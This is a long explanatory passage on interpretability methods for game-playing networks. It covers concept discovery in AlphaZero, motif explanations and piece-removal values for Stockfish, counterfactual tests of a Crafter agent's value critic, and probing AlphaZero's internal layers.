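In a position with $M = 3$ and $K = -1$, the first formula gives $6 - 1 = 5$. The second, with $A = 2$ and $B = 4$, gives $3 + 2 = 5$. The two formulas agree in every possible position, so neither collecting more data nor editing the position and watching the output can distinguish them.

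Shapley values do not show which pair of concepts the network uses. If material ($M$) and king safety ($K$) are uncorrelated and have equal variance, material accounts for 80 per cent of the variance in the evaluation and king safety for 20. If the same evaluation is described in terms of soundness and greed, soundness accounts for 90 per cent and greed for 10. Both descriptions are accurate, but the network may not compute any of the four quantities.

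The same trick works for any number of concepts. If $\mathbf{c}$ is a list of concepts with weights $\mathbf{w}$, and $T$ is any invertible matrix, the new concepts $T\mathbf{c}$ with weights $(T^{-1})^{\top}\mathbf{w}$ give identical predictions. People prefer material and king safety to soundness and greed because they already think in those terms, so their preference is not evidence of which concepts the network uses. That evidence has to come from the network's internal computation.

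### Concepts extracted from AlphaZero

One response is to look for concepts inside the network without starting from a human list. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, did this by comparing lines of play that AlphaZero's search preferred with lines it rated lower. They treated a concept as a direction in the network's activations, represented by a vector $\mathbf{v}$:

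1. They chose positions in which two versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart, preferred different moves. Knowledge that distinguishes these versions probably arose late in training.
2. They ran the search from each position and took the best line along with several inferior ones, some of which branched off a move or two later. They discarded pairs that the search rated about equally.
3. They recorded the activations $\mathbf{z}_t^{+}$ at each step $t$ of the best line and $\mathbf{z}_t^{-}$ at the same step of an inferior line. They then solved

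$$\min \lVert \mathbf{v} \rVert_1 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbf{v}^{\top}\mathbf{z}_t^{+} \ge \mathbf{v}^{\top}\mathbf{z}_t^{-} \ \text{ for all } t \le T.$$

The constraints require the concept to be at least as strong along the best line as along the inferior one. In practice, the constraints need a positive margin, because $\mathbf{v} = 0$ would otherwise satisfy them all. For plans that prevent something, such as the loss of a piece, the researchers reversed the inequality.

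The norm $\lVert \mathbf{v} \rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the vector's entries, and minimising it favours vectors that use few of the network's activations. This can help us choose between vocabularies that otherwise fit equally well. If one activation tracked $M$ and another tracked $K$, a vector for material would need one non-zero entry, while a vector for soundness would need two. The method therefore depends on the network representing each concept with only a few activations. If the network spreads its concepts over many activations, the sparsest vector may not correspond to any of them.

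Schut and colleagues looked for concepts in layers 19 and 23, where AlphaZero's games produced more varied activations than grandmasters' games. Layer 23 is a policy layer, so concepts found there relate more directly to the choice of moves than to the value output. Value estimates still matter to the method because the search uses them to rank lines.

The researchers filtered the candidate vectors by testing whether each concept could be taught to an early version of AlphaZero. They collected prototypes of each concept, meaning new positions whose best and inferior lines satisfied the same inequalities, then trained the early version on some prototypes and tested it on others. Before this training, it preferred the same move as the final network less than 20 per cent of the time. They kept a concept if the training helped, and compared the results with training on random positions from AlphaZero's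 games. This teachability filter removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates.

A novelty test removed 27.1 per cent of the remaining concepts. It measured how accurately combinations of activation patterns from human games could reconstruct a concept vector, then did the same with patterns from AlphaZero's games. A concept passed if AlphaZero's patterns always gave the smaller error. Out of every 1,000 candidates, about 17 would survive both filters. Passing the novelty test does not prove that an idea is new to people, because an idea that grandmasters know but rarely get to use could also pass.

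Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to learn the surviving concepts. Each attempted a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's continuations, and then attempted new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. Together they solved 13 of 52 puzzles before seeing the continuations and 24 of 51 afterwards. All four improved, one from 0 of 12 to 5 of 12 and another only from 6 of 16 to 7 of 15. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

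Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept. The grandmasters may have learned the particular ideas, or just learned to expect strange moves from AlphaZero. A control group that studied unrelated AlphaZero positions would have helped separate these explanations.

In one puzzle, AlphaZero moves a bishop to provoke a pawn move in front of Black's king, then retreats the bishop to the square where the grandmaster wanted to put it immediately. A few moves later White trades the queen, conventionally worth nine points, for a bishop and a knight worth six together. White is better because the pawn move weakened Black's king, and would be losing if Black had not made that move. Material and king safety describe parts of this plan, but the researchers could not say exactly what it had in common with other prototypes of the same concept. Their method produces a vector and a set of examples,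 so people have to work out a verbal description themselves.

### Testing discovered motifs on new continuations

Another approach starts with concepts stated in words and tests whether they apply generally. *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (Press and Golubev, 2026) uses language models to propose motifs, which are yes-or-no properties of a position written as short programs. Its method, BinProp, checks each motif on 100,000 winning and 100,000 losing positions, as judged by a chess engine. For example, "the player to move is ahead in material" is true of 61.5 per cent of the winning positions and 5.5 per cent of the losing ones. BinProp keeps a motif if the gap between the two percentages exceeds one percentage point and the motif does not largely duplicate a better one.

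To explain why Stockfish 18 prefers one move to another, BinProp selects motifs that tend to appear after the better move and not after the worse one. Press and Golubev tested these explanations on 100 positions from master games. For each they generated several continuations and showed the language model four favourable and four unfavourable outcomes. They then tested the motifs on 24 unseen positions in three groups of eight:

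- positions after the better move that preserved its advantage
- positions after the worse move
- "nearby negatives", in which play began with the better move but a later mistake lost the advantage

A motif's score is its lowest accuracy on any of the three groups. The nearby negatives lower the scores of motifs that reflect accidental differences. For example, "Black has a pawn on d6" may separate the examples perfectly, but it will probably stay true after a later mistake and so score zero.

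When Press and Golubev asked the models for motifs directly, most of the answers were of this kind. Anthropic's Fable 5 averaged 0.031 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 0.062. BinProp raised these averages to 0.296 and 0.205, and improved the scores of all eight models tested. A program that answered at random for each position would still score higher, averaging about 0.35, because its lowest accuracy over three groups of eight would usually be a little below one half. BinProp's motifs typically fail on at least one group.

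Other evidence suggests that the score measures something useful. Press and Golubev sampled sets of ten motifs and fitted a weight to each motif to predict Stockfish's evaluation. The higher a set's score, the more often its predictions matched Stockfish's choice of the better continuation, with a correlation of 0.66. Fifteen titled players preferred BinProp's explanations to the direct ones in 59.9 per cent of 232 comparisons, though the 95 per cent interval (48.5 to 70.9 per cent) includes an even split.

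These motifs describe positions that Stockfish rates highly after a search. The test does not show whether Stockfish's network computes them, and Press and Golubev do not claim that it does. In their results, two different sets of motifs fit almost equally well. Anthropic's Opus 5 produced 30 motifs, 20 of them about a single idea such as dangerous passed pawns, and this set scored 0.291. Fable 5 produced 20 motifs, 19 of which combined several ideas, and its set scored 0.296.

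## Changing the position and comparing the values

Regression compares positions that differ in many ways, so a feature missing from the formula can distort the weights. A counterfactual edit avoids this by changing only one part of a state. The researcher compares the value output before and after the edit. In chess, the simplest edit is to remove a piece.

### Removing one piece

Let $E(P)$ be the evaluation of position $P$ from White's side, and let $P \setminus x$ be the same position without piece $x$. The value of the piece in that position is

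$$v_x = E(P) - E(P \setminus x).$$

If White's evaluation is +0.4 with a particular white knight on the board and −3.1 without it, the knight is worth 3.5 pawns in that position. Black's pieces normally get negative values, because removing them improves White's evaluation.

The other pieces stay where they are, but their roles can change. Removing a pawn may open a file for a rook, and removing a knight may leave another piece undefended. All these effects count towards $v_x$, so it measures everything the piece does in the position, not just its material value.

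In April 2026, *PAWN* applied this definition to 533,540 positions from classical games between grandmaster-level players. The researchers had Stockfish 17 evaluate each position, then evaluate it again after removing each piece except the kings in turn, which gave about 12.3 million piece values. They could not compute about 1 per cent of the values, partly because a position becomes illegal if the removed piece was all that shielded a king from attack by the side to move.

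They took each piece type's median value, averaged the medians for White and Black, and divided by the pawn's value. This gave 3.29 for a knight, 3.54 for a bishop, 3.77 for a rook and 5.14 for a queen. For the same pieces, means give 3.06, 3.29, 3.69 and 4.92. On either measure, a rook is worth little more than a bishop, and a queen is worth about five pawns instead of the usual nine.

These evaluations include search, to a nominal depth of 20 half-moves. According to Stockfish's documentation, the engine abandons most lines earlier and follows some beyond that depth. If a knight is the only defender of a rook, removing the knight lets the search find the capture of the rook, and the knight's value includes that loss. The figures therefore describe the whole engine, not just its network.

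A piece's value also varies a lot between positions, which the averages don't show. Because evaluating every position twice is slow, the researchers trained small networks to predict $v_x$ directly. Networks that received only the piece's type, colour and square had an average error of 78 centipawns on new games. Adding a summary of the whole board reduced the error to 65. In one pair of positions, each with a black bishop on g7, the network with the board summary predicted a value of 4.5 pawns for the bishop when White's pawns blocked it and 9.5 when it had an open diagonal. The network without the summary predicted 5.4 for both because its inputs were the same.

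### Removing pieces in combination

Removing one piece at a time can mislead when another piece could do the same job. *Towards Piece-by-Piece Explanations for Chess Positions with SHAP* (Spinnato, 2025) gives the example of an endgame in which White has rooks on e3 and e4 against a black queen. The table shows White's estimated winning chances for every combination of these pieces, with a dead draw counted as 50 per cent.

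| Pieces on the board besides the kings | White's chances |
|---|---|
| Both rooks and the queen | 50.0% |
| Rook on e4 and the queen | 27.7% |
| Rook on e3 and the queen | 28.3% |
| Queen | 1.7% |
| Both rooks | 99.7% |
| Rook on e4 | 98.3% |
| Rook on e3 | 98.0% |
| None | 50.0% |

In the position with both rooks and no queen, removing either rook lowers the value for White by less than 2 percentage points, because White can still win with the other. Adding the two single removals puts the rooks' combined worth at 3.1 points, but removing both lowers the value by 49.7 points.

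Spinnato's solution is SHAP, a method that applies Shapley values to the inputs of a model, here the pieces. The starting point is a board with only the kings. In the full position, the rook on e4 adds 48.3 points if it comes first and 21.7 if it comes last. In between, it adds 1.7 if the other rook is already there and 26.0 if the queen is. Of the six possible orders, two put it first, two put it last, and one gives each of the middle cases:

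$$\phi = \frac{2(48.3) + 1.7 + 26.0 + 2(21.7)}{6} \approx 28$$

The other rook also gets 28 and the queen gets −56, so the three values cancel and leave White at 50 per cent. Removing each piece on its own from the same position gives 21.7, 22.3 and −49.7, which do not add up to the evaluation.

A Shapley value is harder to interpret than the effect of a single removal. White loses 21.7 points when the rook is taken off e4, while the rook's Shapley value, 28, is an average over several different boards. Spinnato warns against confusing the two. In another of the paper's examples, a rook hemmed in by pawns gets 0.32 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the opponent's free rook gets 0.56. Many of the boards averaged to get 0.32 lack some of the pawns that confine the rook, so the figure may overstate the rook's usefulness in the actual position.

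The number of combinations also doubles with each piece. Spinnato puts the practical limit at about 14 pieces besides the kings, or 16,384 combinations, which take about five minutes. A middlegame with 28 such pieces has 268 million, so a program can only sample them. When a combination is illegal, Spinnato's program gives the move to the other side. If the combination is still illegal, the program assigns it 0.5, the value of a draw, and includes that in the average.

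### How a bounded output shrinks the large pieces

Removing a piece can also give a misleading estimate of its value when the network's output is bounded. Suppose the output is $\tanh(0.2M)$, where $M$ is the material balance in pawns. Removing a pawn from a level position changes the output by $\tanh(0.2) = 0.197$, and removing a queen changes it by $\tanh(1.8) = 0.947$. The queen seems to be worth 4.8 pawns, although $M$ counts it as nine.

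| Piece | Value inside tanh | Change in output | Change relative to a pawn | *PAWN* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pawn | 1 | 0.197 | 1 | 1 |
| Knight | 3 | 0.537 | 2.7 | 3.29 |
| Bishop | 3 | 0.537 | 2.7 | 3.54 |
| Rook | 5 | 0.762 | 3.9 | 3.77 |
| Queen | 9 | 0.947 | 4.8 | 5.14 |

The compression depends on the scale. With 0.05 per pawn instead of 0.2, the queen would measure 8.4 pawns. Researchers can undo the compression when they know the function. For AlphaZero, they can read the score that the value head computes before applying tanh.

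*PAWN* offers a similar explanation for its low rook and queen values. Stockfish's scores have been tied to the probability of winning since version 15.1, so the paper suggests that each further loss of material matters less once a side is clearly losing. The table seems to support this explanation, but Stockfish's documentation describes a different kind of calibration.

The developers' note on NextChessMove shows that they made this change by rescaling the engine's internal value $v$. In effect, the displayed score is

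$$s = \frac{100\,v}{a},$$

where $a$ is the internal value at which the engine wins half its games. The score is in centipawns and has no upper limit of the kind that tanh imposes. Dividing every evaluation by the same $a$ cannot change the ratio between two pieces. If removing a pawn costs 500 internal units and removing a queen costs 2,600, the ratio is 5.2 both before and after the rescaling.

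In later versions, $a$ varies slightly with the amount of material on the board. With the settings in Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20250329-1054* (2025), $a$ is about 370 when all the pieces are present and about 391 at the lowest material count the formula covers. This variation could change a queen's value by a few per cent but could not nearly halve it. According to Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260901-1504* (2026), a more recent recalibration also affects only the displayed scores and the win, draw and loss figures.

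Any compression must therefore happen earlier, in the network or the search. The explanation in *PAWN* could still be right if applied there. Recent Stockfish networks have learned from Leela Chess Zero's scores. Leela's value output is bounded like AlphaZero's, and some of the resulting compression may have carried over to Stockfish.

Another possible cause is that Stockfish 17 had two networks, including a smaller one that Stockfish 16.1 had introduced for easily decided positions. In one copy of Stockfish's source code, the engine switches to the smaller network when the material difference exceeds 962 internal units, about 4.6 times the 208 units that the old formula gave a pawn. If material is level, removing a rook or queen crosses that threshold, while removing a knight or bishop normally doesn't. This matches the results, in which only the rook and queen seem undervalued.

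In such cases, $E(P)$ may come mainly from one network and $E(P \setminus x)$ from the other, so the difference includes any disagreement between them. According to the developers' note that Bandihole reproduces in *Dual NNUE-new leaf in Stockfish dev*, the small network was trained only on positions with a large material difference. It was also less accurate than the large one. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260504-0632* (2026) describes a game in which the engine apparently misjudged a fortress, a defensive setup that the stronger side cannot break, because the material difference sent every position to the small network.

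This doesn't show that the small network undervalued rooks and queens, since a less accurate network could err in either direction. Stockfish 19 has only one network, so repeating the removals with it would show how much the small network contributed.

### Edits in a survival game

The same approach works outside chess, wherever researchers can change a state precisely. *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* (Naderi, Akherati and Chen, 2026) applied it to an agent that plays Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional version of Minecraft. The agent collects materials, makes tools, fights creatures and looks for food and water. Its final goal is to mine a diamond, which requires an iron pickaxe.

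Crafter has 22 achievements, and each gives a reward of 1 the first time the agent completes it in an episode. The agent also receives 0.1 for each point of health it gains and −0.1 for each point it loses. Health has a maximum of 9 and falls when food, water or energy runs out. Every episode has a new map, and the agent sees only the part around it. The agent has no memory of earlier steps.

The researchers trained the agent with proximal policy optimization, a common algorithm that does not build an explicit model of the environment. One network output, the policy, chooses the actions, and the critic estimates the future reward with a discount factor of 0.99. After 10 billion steps they froze the network and recorded 10,000 new episodes. They then tested the critic as follows:

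1. They selected recorded states with some property, such as a diamond directly in front of the agent.
2. They made several edited versions of each state, for example with and without the diamond.
3. They used the rules of the game to decide which version should have the highest value, or how the versions should rank.
4. They ran the critic on each version and counted a success if its values followed the expected ordering.

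The table gives the success rates and the rates to expect from a critic whose outputs were independent random numbers.

| Test | Cases | Expected ordering | Success | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory | 10,000 | A late-game inventory lowers the value in both early and late surroundings | 89.1% | 25% |
| Diamond | 3,483 | Diamond with iron pickaxe beats the three other combinations | 95.61% | 25% |
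| Iron | 6,567 | Iron with stone pickaxe beats the three other combinations | 87.67% | 25% |
| Plant | 1,883 | A ripe plant beats an unripe one | 99.31% | 50% |
| Water | 9,473 | Water in view adds most when health and water reserves are both low | 82.25% | 23.4% |
| Food | 9,692 | A cow in view adds most when health and food reserves are both low | 83.24% | 23.4% |

The water test compares four differences, each the value with water in view minus the value without it. The four cases combine a health of 2 or 9 with a water reserve of 0 or 9. The difference with a health of 2 and no reserve must be positive and the largest of the four. With random values, that difference is the largest a quarter of the time, and the largest of four is positive 15 times out of 16, so the chance rate is $\frac{1}{4} \times \frac{15}{16}$, or 23.4 per cent.

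Most failures in this test involved health. In 98.47 per cent of low-health states, the critic assigned a higher value to visible water when the reserve was empty than when it was full. With the reserve empty, it assigned a higher value to water at low health than at full health in only 85.63 per cent of cases. The results for food were similar.

The inventory result makes sense because each achievement is rewarded only once. Although tools are useful, a full inventory is a sign that the agent has already collected many of the rewards. The critic has no memory, but it can use the inventory as a record of progress. In one episode, the predicted value started high, fell close to zero by about step 300, and rose briefly when the agent found a diamond at step 610.

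### What the orderings test

All six success rates are far above chance, but chance is a weak baseline. A critic that adds 1.0 for a diamond and 0.2 for an iron pickaxe would pass the diamond test every time, because the state with both gets 1.2, the highest value of the four states. But this critic has not learned that the diamond needs the pickaxe, since it adds 1.0 for the diamond with or without the pickaxe.

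The diamond test rules out a purely additive critic only if the pickaxe lowers the value when there is no diamond. The inventory result makes that plausible. However, the inventory test swapped all twelve entries at once, so it doesn't isolate the effect of an iron pickaxe. A more direct test would compare how much the diamond adds with and without the pickaxe:

$$\big[V(\text{diamond, pickaxe}) - V(\text{pickaxe})\big] - \big[V(\text{diamond}) - V(\text{neither})\big]$$

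This difference is zero for any additive critic and positive for one that has learned the requirement. The water and food tests already use such differences, so they are better evidence of an interaction despite their lower success rates.

The expected ordering may also be wrong. Naderi and colleagues report that a state with stone in view and a wood pickaxe usually gets a lower value than the same state without the pickaxe, although the agent needs the pickaxe to collect stone. They treat this as a limitation of the method for common resources. But the critic may be right, because stone gives a reward only once, and an agent without even a wood pickaxe probably has most of its achievements still to come. The rules for collecting stone do not determine which state has the higher expected return.

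### Episodes that end in lava

The agent walked into lava and died in 69.0 per cent of the 10,000 episodes. The rate was 78.0 per cent when it had collected a diamond and 64.2 per cent when it had not. Lava ends the episode without any negative reward, while hunger and thirst reduce health one point at a time, and each lost point lowers the reward by 0.1.

For an agent with few achievements left, continuing can therefore have a negative expected return. Losing a point of health now and regaining it ten steps later gives $-0.1 + 0.1 \times 0.99^{10} \approx -0.01$. Losing all nine points reduces the return by up to 0.9, but entering lava carries no penalty. The critic's value was negative in 71.84 per cent of the states just before the agent entered lava. Food, water or energy was at 2 or below in 99.2 per cent of these states, although health was still full in 57.2 per cent. Naderi and colleagues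 call states with negative values "depressed", but the reward rules are enough to explain why the agent enters lava.

They then trained another agent with a penalty of 2 for any death, including death in lava. This agent no longer ended its episodes in that way, and it collected diamonds and ate ripe plants much more often. The penalty also encourages the agent to delay death, because discounting reduces the penalty for a death 100 steps away to $2 \times 0.99^{100} \approx 0.73$.

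Some of the original lava deaths may have been accidents, especially where the predicted value was positive, and a penalty would teach an agent to avoid those too. Each reward scheme also had only one training run. If the researchers compared the two agents at 10 billion steps, the learning rates may also have differed. The original agent's schedule ran to 100 billion steps, so its learning rate had fallen by only about a tenth, while the new agent had completed its schedule. That difference could explain part of the improvement in diamonds and plants.

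### A world model or rewarded combinations?

Naderi and colleagues conclude that the critic contains an implicit world model, meaning that it has learned enough about how the environment works to predict the future. Their main argument is that a critic that had only learned to associate diamonds with reward would raise its value whenever a diamond appeared, whereas one that had learned the rules would do so only if the agent could mine the diamond.

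A weaker explanation also fits the results. Having a diamond in front and an iron pickaxe in the inventory is itself a pattern that comes before a reward, so a critic could learn the average return for each of the four combinations and pass the test without representing what happens next. The choice of states makes this easier, because every diamond state comes from the step just before the agent collected the diamond. The plant and iron tests also use states one action away from the reward, and the water and food tests use states five steps before the agent drank or ate.

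Each episode has a new map, so the critic must do more than memorise whole scenes. It combines information about the surroundings, the inventory and the agent's needs in ways that mostly agree with the rules. If a world model only has to reflect some facts about the environment, these results are good evidence that the critic has one. They are much weaker evidence that it predicts future states.

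Editing the route could provide a harder test. Suppose a diamond is in view and the researcher adds a barrier that forces a detour of 20 steps. With a discount factor of 0.99, the diamond's contribution to the value should fall to about 82 per cent of what it was, apart from the effect of any new risks on the way. If the barrier closes the route completely, that contribution should disappear. A critic could learn some of these cases as patterns too, but this is less plausible the more the layouts differ from those in training.

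### Edited states unlike any in training

All these methods work only if the network gives meaningful values for the edited states. But an edit can produce a combination of features that never occurred in the states the network was trained on.

Suppose a Crafter agent always makes a stone sword immediately after a stone pickaxe, so that nearly every state in training has both or neither. Let $a$ be 1 if the agent has the pickaxe and $b$ be 1 if it has the sword. Three critics could then fit the training data equally well:

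$$V = -a, \qquad V = -b, \qquad V = -2a + b$$

All three give −1 when the agent has both tools and 0 when it has neither. If a researcher removes the sword but leaves the pickaxe, the three give −1, 0 and −2 respectively. Training never determined which answer is right. The response to the edit is a real property of the network, but it is weak evidence of what the agent learned to expect in situations that actually occur.

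Some edits to the Crafter states carry more of this risk than others. Changing a ripe plant to an unripe one produces a familiar scene, since the agent often sees plants before they ripen. Placing a late-game inventory in early-game surroundings may produce a less familiar one. Naderi and colleagues replaced diamonds with stone, which looks natural and still blocks the agent's path. But the agent can mine stone, so the replacement isn't entirely neutral.

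A grandmaster position with one queen deleted is legal but unlikely to arise in a serious game, because a player who loses a queen has usually gained something in return. Stockfish's networks have trained on many positions with a large material difference. AlphaZero may have trained on fewer, since in most training games it resigned once its value fell to −0.9. Its input also includes the seven previous positions, so if a researcher deletes a queen only from the current board, the input shows a queen vanishing without a capture, which cannot happen in a game.

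Engines do not detect this kind of problem. Stockfish 19 checks positions more strictly than earlier versions and stops with an error if one is invalid, but it evaluates any legal position, however strange. Editing a network's internal activations carries the same risk, and there is no legality rule to exclude the worst cases.

Researchers can check the value of an edited state by playing on from it. In Crafter, they could start the simulator from that state many times and compare the average return with the critic's value. For chess, Pav's games between copies of Stockfish 17.1 offer a rough check, because they began with pieces missing. In those games, a rook was worth 3.6 pawns and a queen 4.9, close to the 3.77 and 5.14 in *PAWN*. Pav measured value by the odds of winning and used a shallow search, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that the low rook and queen values are not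 simply errors on unfamiliar positions.

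## Reading concepts from the network's internal layers

Surrogate models and counterfactual edits rely on the value output, and very different internal computations can produce the same output. Probes use the activations inside the network. In 2021, McGrath and colleagues trained probes for about 200 chess concepts on AlphaZero, at every layer and at many points in training. Their results show which concepts a simple formula can recover from the activations, and at which layer and point in training each one becomes recoverable.

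### Fitting and scoring a probe

For each concept, the procedure was as follows:

1. The researchers took positions from 100,000 human games and removed duplicates. They used up to 100,000 positions to train each probe, and others to tune and test it. For yes-or-no concepts, half the positions had the concept and half did not.
2. A program computed the concept's value $c_n$ for each position $n$.
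3. They ran the network on each position and recorded the 16,384 activations $\mathbf{z}_n^l$ after layer $l$. Each of the 20 blocks counts as one layer.
4. They chose the weights $\mathbf{w}$ and constant $b$ that minimised

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_n \left(\mathbf{w}^{\top}\mathbf{z}_n^l + b - c_n\right)^2 + \lambda\lVert\mathbf{w}\rVert_1 + \lambda|b|.$$

5. They scored the probe on the test positions, then repeated the fit for every layer and every checkpoint (a version of the network saved during training).

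AlphaZero's parameters stayed fixed throughout. For yes-or-no concepts, the probe converts its weighted sum of the layer's activations into a number between 0 and 1. The penalty $\lambda$ pushes most of the weights to zero, so the probe can use only a small part of the layer. The researchers kept the probes simple because a powerful probe could work out the concept from the piece locations by itself, and its success would then reveal little about AlphaZero.

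For numerical concepts, the score is $r^2$, which here is the share of the concept's variance that the probe explains. An $r^2$ of 0.75 means the squared error is a quarter of the concept's variance, so the typical error is half a standard deviation. For yes-or-no concepts, the score is twice the accuracy minus 1, which gives 0 for guessing and 0.8 for 90 per cent accuracy.

The input already describes the position completely, so a program could compute any of these concepts from it. A rising score therefore means that the layers have put this information into a form that a weighted sum can use, not that they have added any.

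McGrath and colleagues therefore trained probes on the raw input as a control. If a probe predicts a concept as well from the input as from layer 10, the network's computation has not made that concept easier to read. They also trained probes to predict a random number assigned to each position, and these scored zero everywhere. This second control is weaker than it looks, because no probe can predict independent random numbers for unseen positions. It would detect a mistake such as test positions leaking into the training set, but not a probe that computes concepts by itself.

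The 2022 journal version adds a more useful baseline, the untrained network. Its random filters combine the input in thousands of ways, and some of these combinations may happen to make a concept easier to read. McGrath and colleagues found that many concepts scored low both in the untrained network and on the raw input, so the later rise in their scores must come from training.

### What became readable, and where

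Stockfish 8's total score, which combines all the terms of its evaluation, was one of the most complex concepts. Its $r^2$ was very low early in training, began to rise substantially after 16,000 steps and levelled off at 128,000. From 64,000 steps on, it exceeded 0.75 after ten layers.

Scores for many other concepts began to rise at about 32,000 training steps, when king safety, threats and mobility also began to predict the value output. In the trained network, scores typically rose over the first ten layers and then stayed level. A second training run gave similar results.

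Part of the rise across layers comes from the network's small filters, which pass information only between nearby squares, so information about a bishop takes several layers to reach a queen on the far side of the board. McGrath and colleagues saw this directly when they broke the activations down into recurring patterns without using concept labels. One pattern in the first layer marked possible diagonal moves, but only those of up to three squares. The opponent's threats of mate in one move became steadily easier to detect in the activations through the whole network, which hints at some look-ahead.

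Some concepts never scored well, especially those about pawns, such as the number of pawns on the same colour of square as a side's bishop. The sparsity penalty may be responsible, since pawns are numerous and spread over many squares. McGrath and colleagues describe a hypothetical layer that marks a capturable queen on whichever square it occupies. A sparse probe might put weight only on the squares where queens are most often captured and miss capturable queens elsewhere, even though the layer contains all the information.

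Each side's total material, counted with the usual weights (pawn 1, knight 3, bishop 3, rook 5, queen 9), was easy to read from the raw input and from every layer, before and after training. The difference between the two totals became readable only with training, and more so in deeper layers. This is puzzling because subtracting a perfect probe for one side's total from a perfect probe for the other's would give a perfect probe for the difference.

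The likely explanation is that the probes for the totals are slightly inaccurate. Suppose each side's material has a standard deviation of 10 points and each probe is typically off by 1 point, which gives an $r^2$ of $1 - 1/100 = 0.99$. Both totals fall as pieces are exchanged, so the difference between them varies much less, say with a standard deviation of 2 points. If the two errors are independent, their variances add to 2, and $r^2$ for the difference is $1 - 2/4 = 0.5$.

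A sparse probe can't remove these errors by giving a precise weight to every piece on every square. McGrath and colleagues conclude that the later layers encode the material difference in relatively few activations. This encoding, which the regression on piece values could not show, suggests that AlphaZero computes something like a material balance, or at least a quantity that closely tracks it.

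### Why some concepts fade in deeper layers

Stockfish's own material score followed a different pattern, becoming harder to read from AlphaZero's later layers after about 100,000 training steps. This score adjusts each piece's value for the phase of the game and the position, rather than using a plain count. The threats and imbalance scores were also easiest to read from an early layer, and their readability then dropped sharply. Imbalance was unreadable by the last layer of the torso, which fits its negligible weight in the formula for the value output.

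One of the two explanations McGrath and colleagues offer is that the network may use the information in further calculations and then discard it. For example, a layer might add a threat score to a mobility score and keep only the sum, from which no probe could recover the exact threat score.

Alternatively, the later layers may keep the information in a non-linear form. Suppose one activation equals the material score $M$ in middlegames and $-M$ in endgames, while another is 1 in middlegames and −1 in endgames. Their product is always $M$. But if both phases are equally common and $M$ has the same distribution in each, the best weighted sum of the two activations predicts $M$ with an $r^2$ of zero.

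Each block adds its result to the activations it receives, which makes it easy for the network to preserve information. McGrath and colleagues measured which pieces on the board were associated with each activation. One activation was associated with opposing central pawns in all 20 layers. Another was associated with an enemy bishop in the centre in the first layer, and with a knight attacking a central square in the last. Changes like this could erase information or be part of re-encoding it, and non-linear probes can help distinguish the two.

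A third possible explanation is that AlphaZero still represents who is ahead in material but comes to weigh the pieces differently from Stockfish. The simple material difference became easier to read in deeper layers, while Stockfish's more elaborate material score became harder to read. Something similar may be true of threats, because specific ones, such as a possible queen capture or mate in one, remained highly readable. A drop in how well a probe can read one engine's formula is therefore weak evidence that the network has lost the human concept behind it.

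The long plateau after layer 10 also leaves half of the network largely unexplained. McGrath and colleagues suggest that the later layers choose moves or compute features that are not on the researchers' list of concepts. They searched these layers for patterns without using labels, but could not interpret most of what they found.

More recent work also looks for features first and names them afterwards. *Chessformer* (2026) describes a transcoder, a model that re-expresses a network's computations as a large set of features, few of which are active at once. The transcoder's 8,192 features come from Maia-3, from a family of networks that predict human moves. Many of the features match forks and pins and respond most strongly on the squares involved. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) extends the approach to attention layers, which combine information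 from different parts of the input. These methods can find features that nobody thought to list in advance, but someone still has to work out what each one means.

### The largest errors involve a queen capture

The probe for Stockfish's total score made a few very large errors, and McGrath and colleagues looked for a pattern in them. At layer 10 of the fully trained network, they took the 0.05 per cent of test positions with the largest errors, or about 15 out of 30,000. In 12 of these, the probe's prediction was more favourable to White than Stockfish's score, and White could capture Black's queen in all 12.

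The disagreement was greatest halfway through an exchange of queens. Suppose Black has just taken White's queen and White is about to recapture. Stockfish 8's static evaluation puts White nine points behind, but in play it searches through the recapture before applying that evaluation. AlphaZero's search can stop in the middle of the exchange and use the network's value there, so that value has to account for the recapture.

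The probe was trained to reproduce Stockfish's score, but it can only combine the information in AlphaZero's activations. If those activations already reflect the recapture, the probe will predict a score more favourable to White than Stockfish's. The error would then reflect a real difference between the engines, which divide the work between evaluation and search differently.

Imperfect probes tend to pull extreme scores towards the average, so they overrate White whenever Stockfish scores White as far behind. That tendency alone would not explain why Black's queen could be taken in all 12 of these positions, because it should also produce errors when White has lost a queen for good. A probe that detected only piece counts would not have made these errors either, because it would have scored White as a queen behind, as Stockfish did.

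Twelve positions are a small sample, although McGrath and colleagues say this was the first combination of concept, layer and checkpoint they tried. A direct test would be to play out the captures in these positions and then compute Stockfish's score. If the explanation is right, most of the disagreement should disappear.

### Replications on open networks

DeepMind has not released AlphaZero's parameters, so other researchers cannot check these results on the same network. Hammersborg and Strümke repeated the probing in *Information based explanation methods for deep learning agents* (2024), using networks that Leela Chess Zero volunteers had trained through self-play. They chose networks with almost the same design as AlphaZero's and probed 12 checkpoints for eight yes-or-no concepts, plus a ninth with random labels.

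The results were very similar to AlphaZero's. The first concept to become strongly readable was whether the player to move is in check, followed soon by threats to either queen. Concepts about pawns were more readable in earlier layers. Since these networks learned from different games, the pattern does not depend on one laboratory's training run. But the replication covers only yes-or-no concepts, so it does not test the result for Stockfish's total score or the fading of its material and threat scores.

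An earlier study, *Reinforcement Learning in an Adaptable Chess Environment for Detecting Human-understandable Concepts* (Hammersborg and Strümke, 2022), shows why the untrained baseline matters. Hammersborg and Strümke trained agents on 4 by 5 and 6 by 6 boards. Probes could detect material advantage and mate threats in the 6 by 6 agent's network before training began. The 4 by 5 agent drew almost all its games against itself, which is the correct result on that board, but throughout training probes could only weakly detect whether it was in check. An agent can evidently play well without encoding a useful concept in a form that a sparse linear probe can detect.

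### Do deeper layers become less human?

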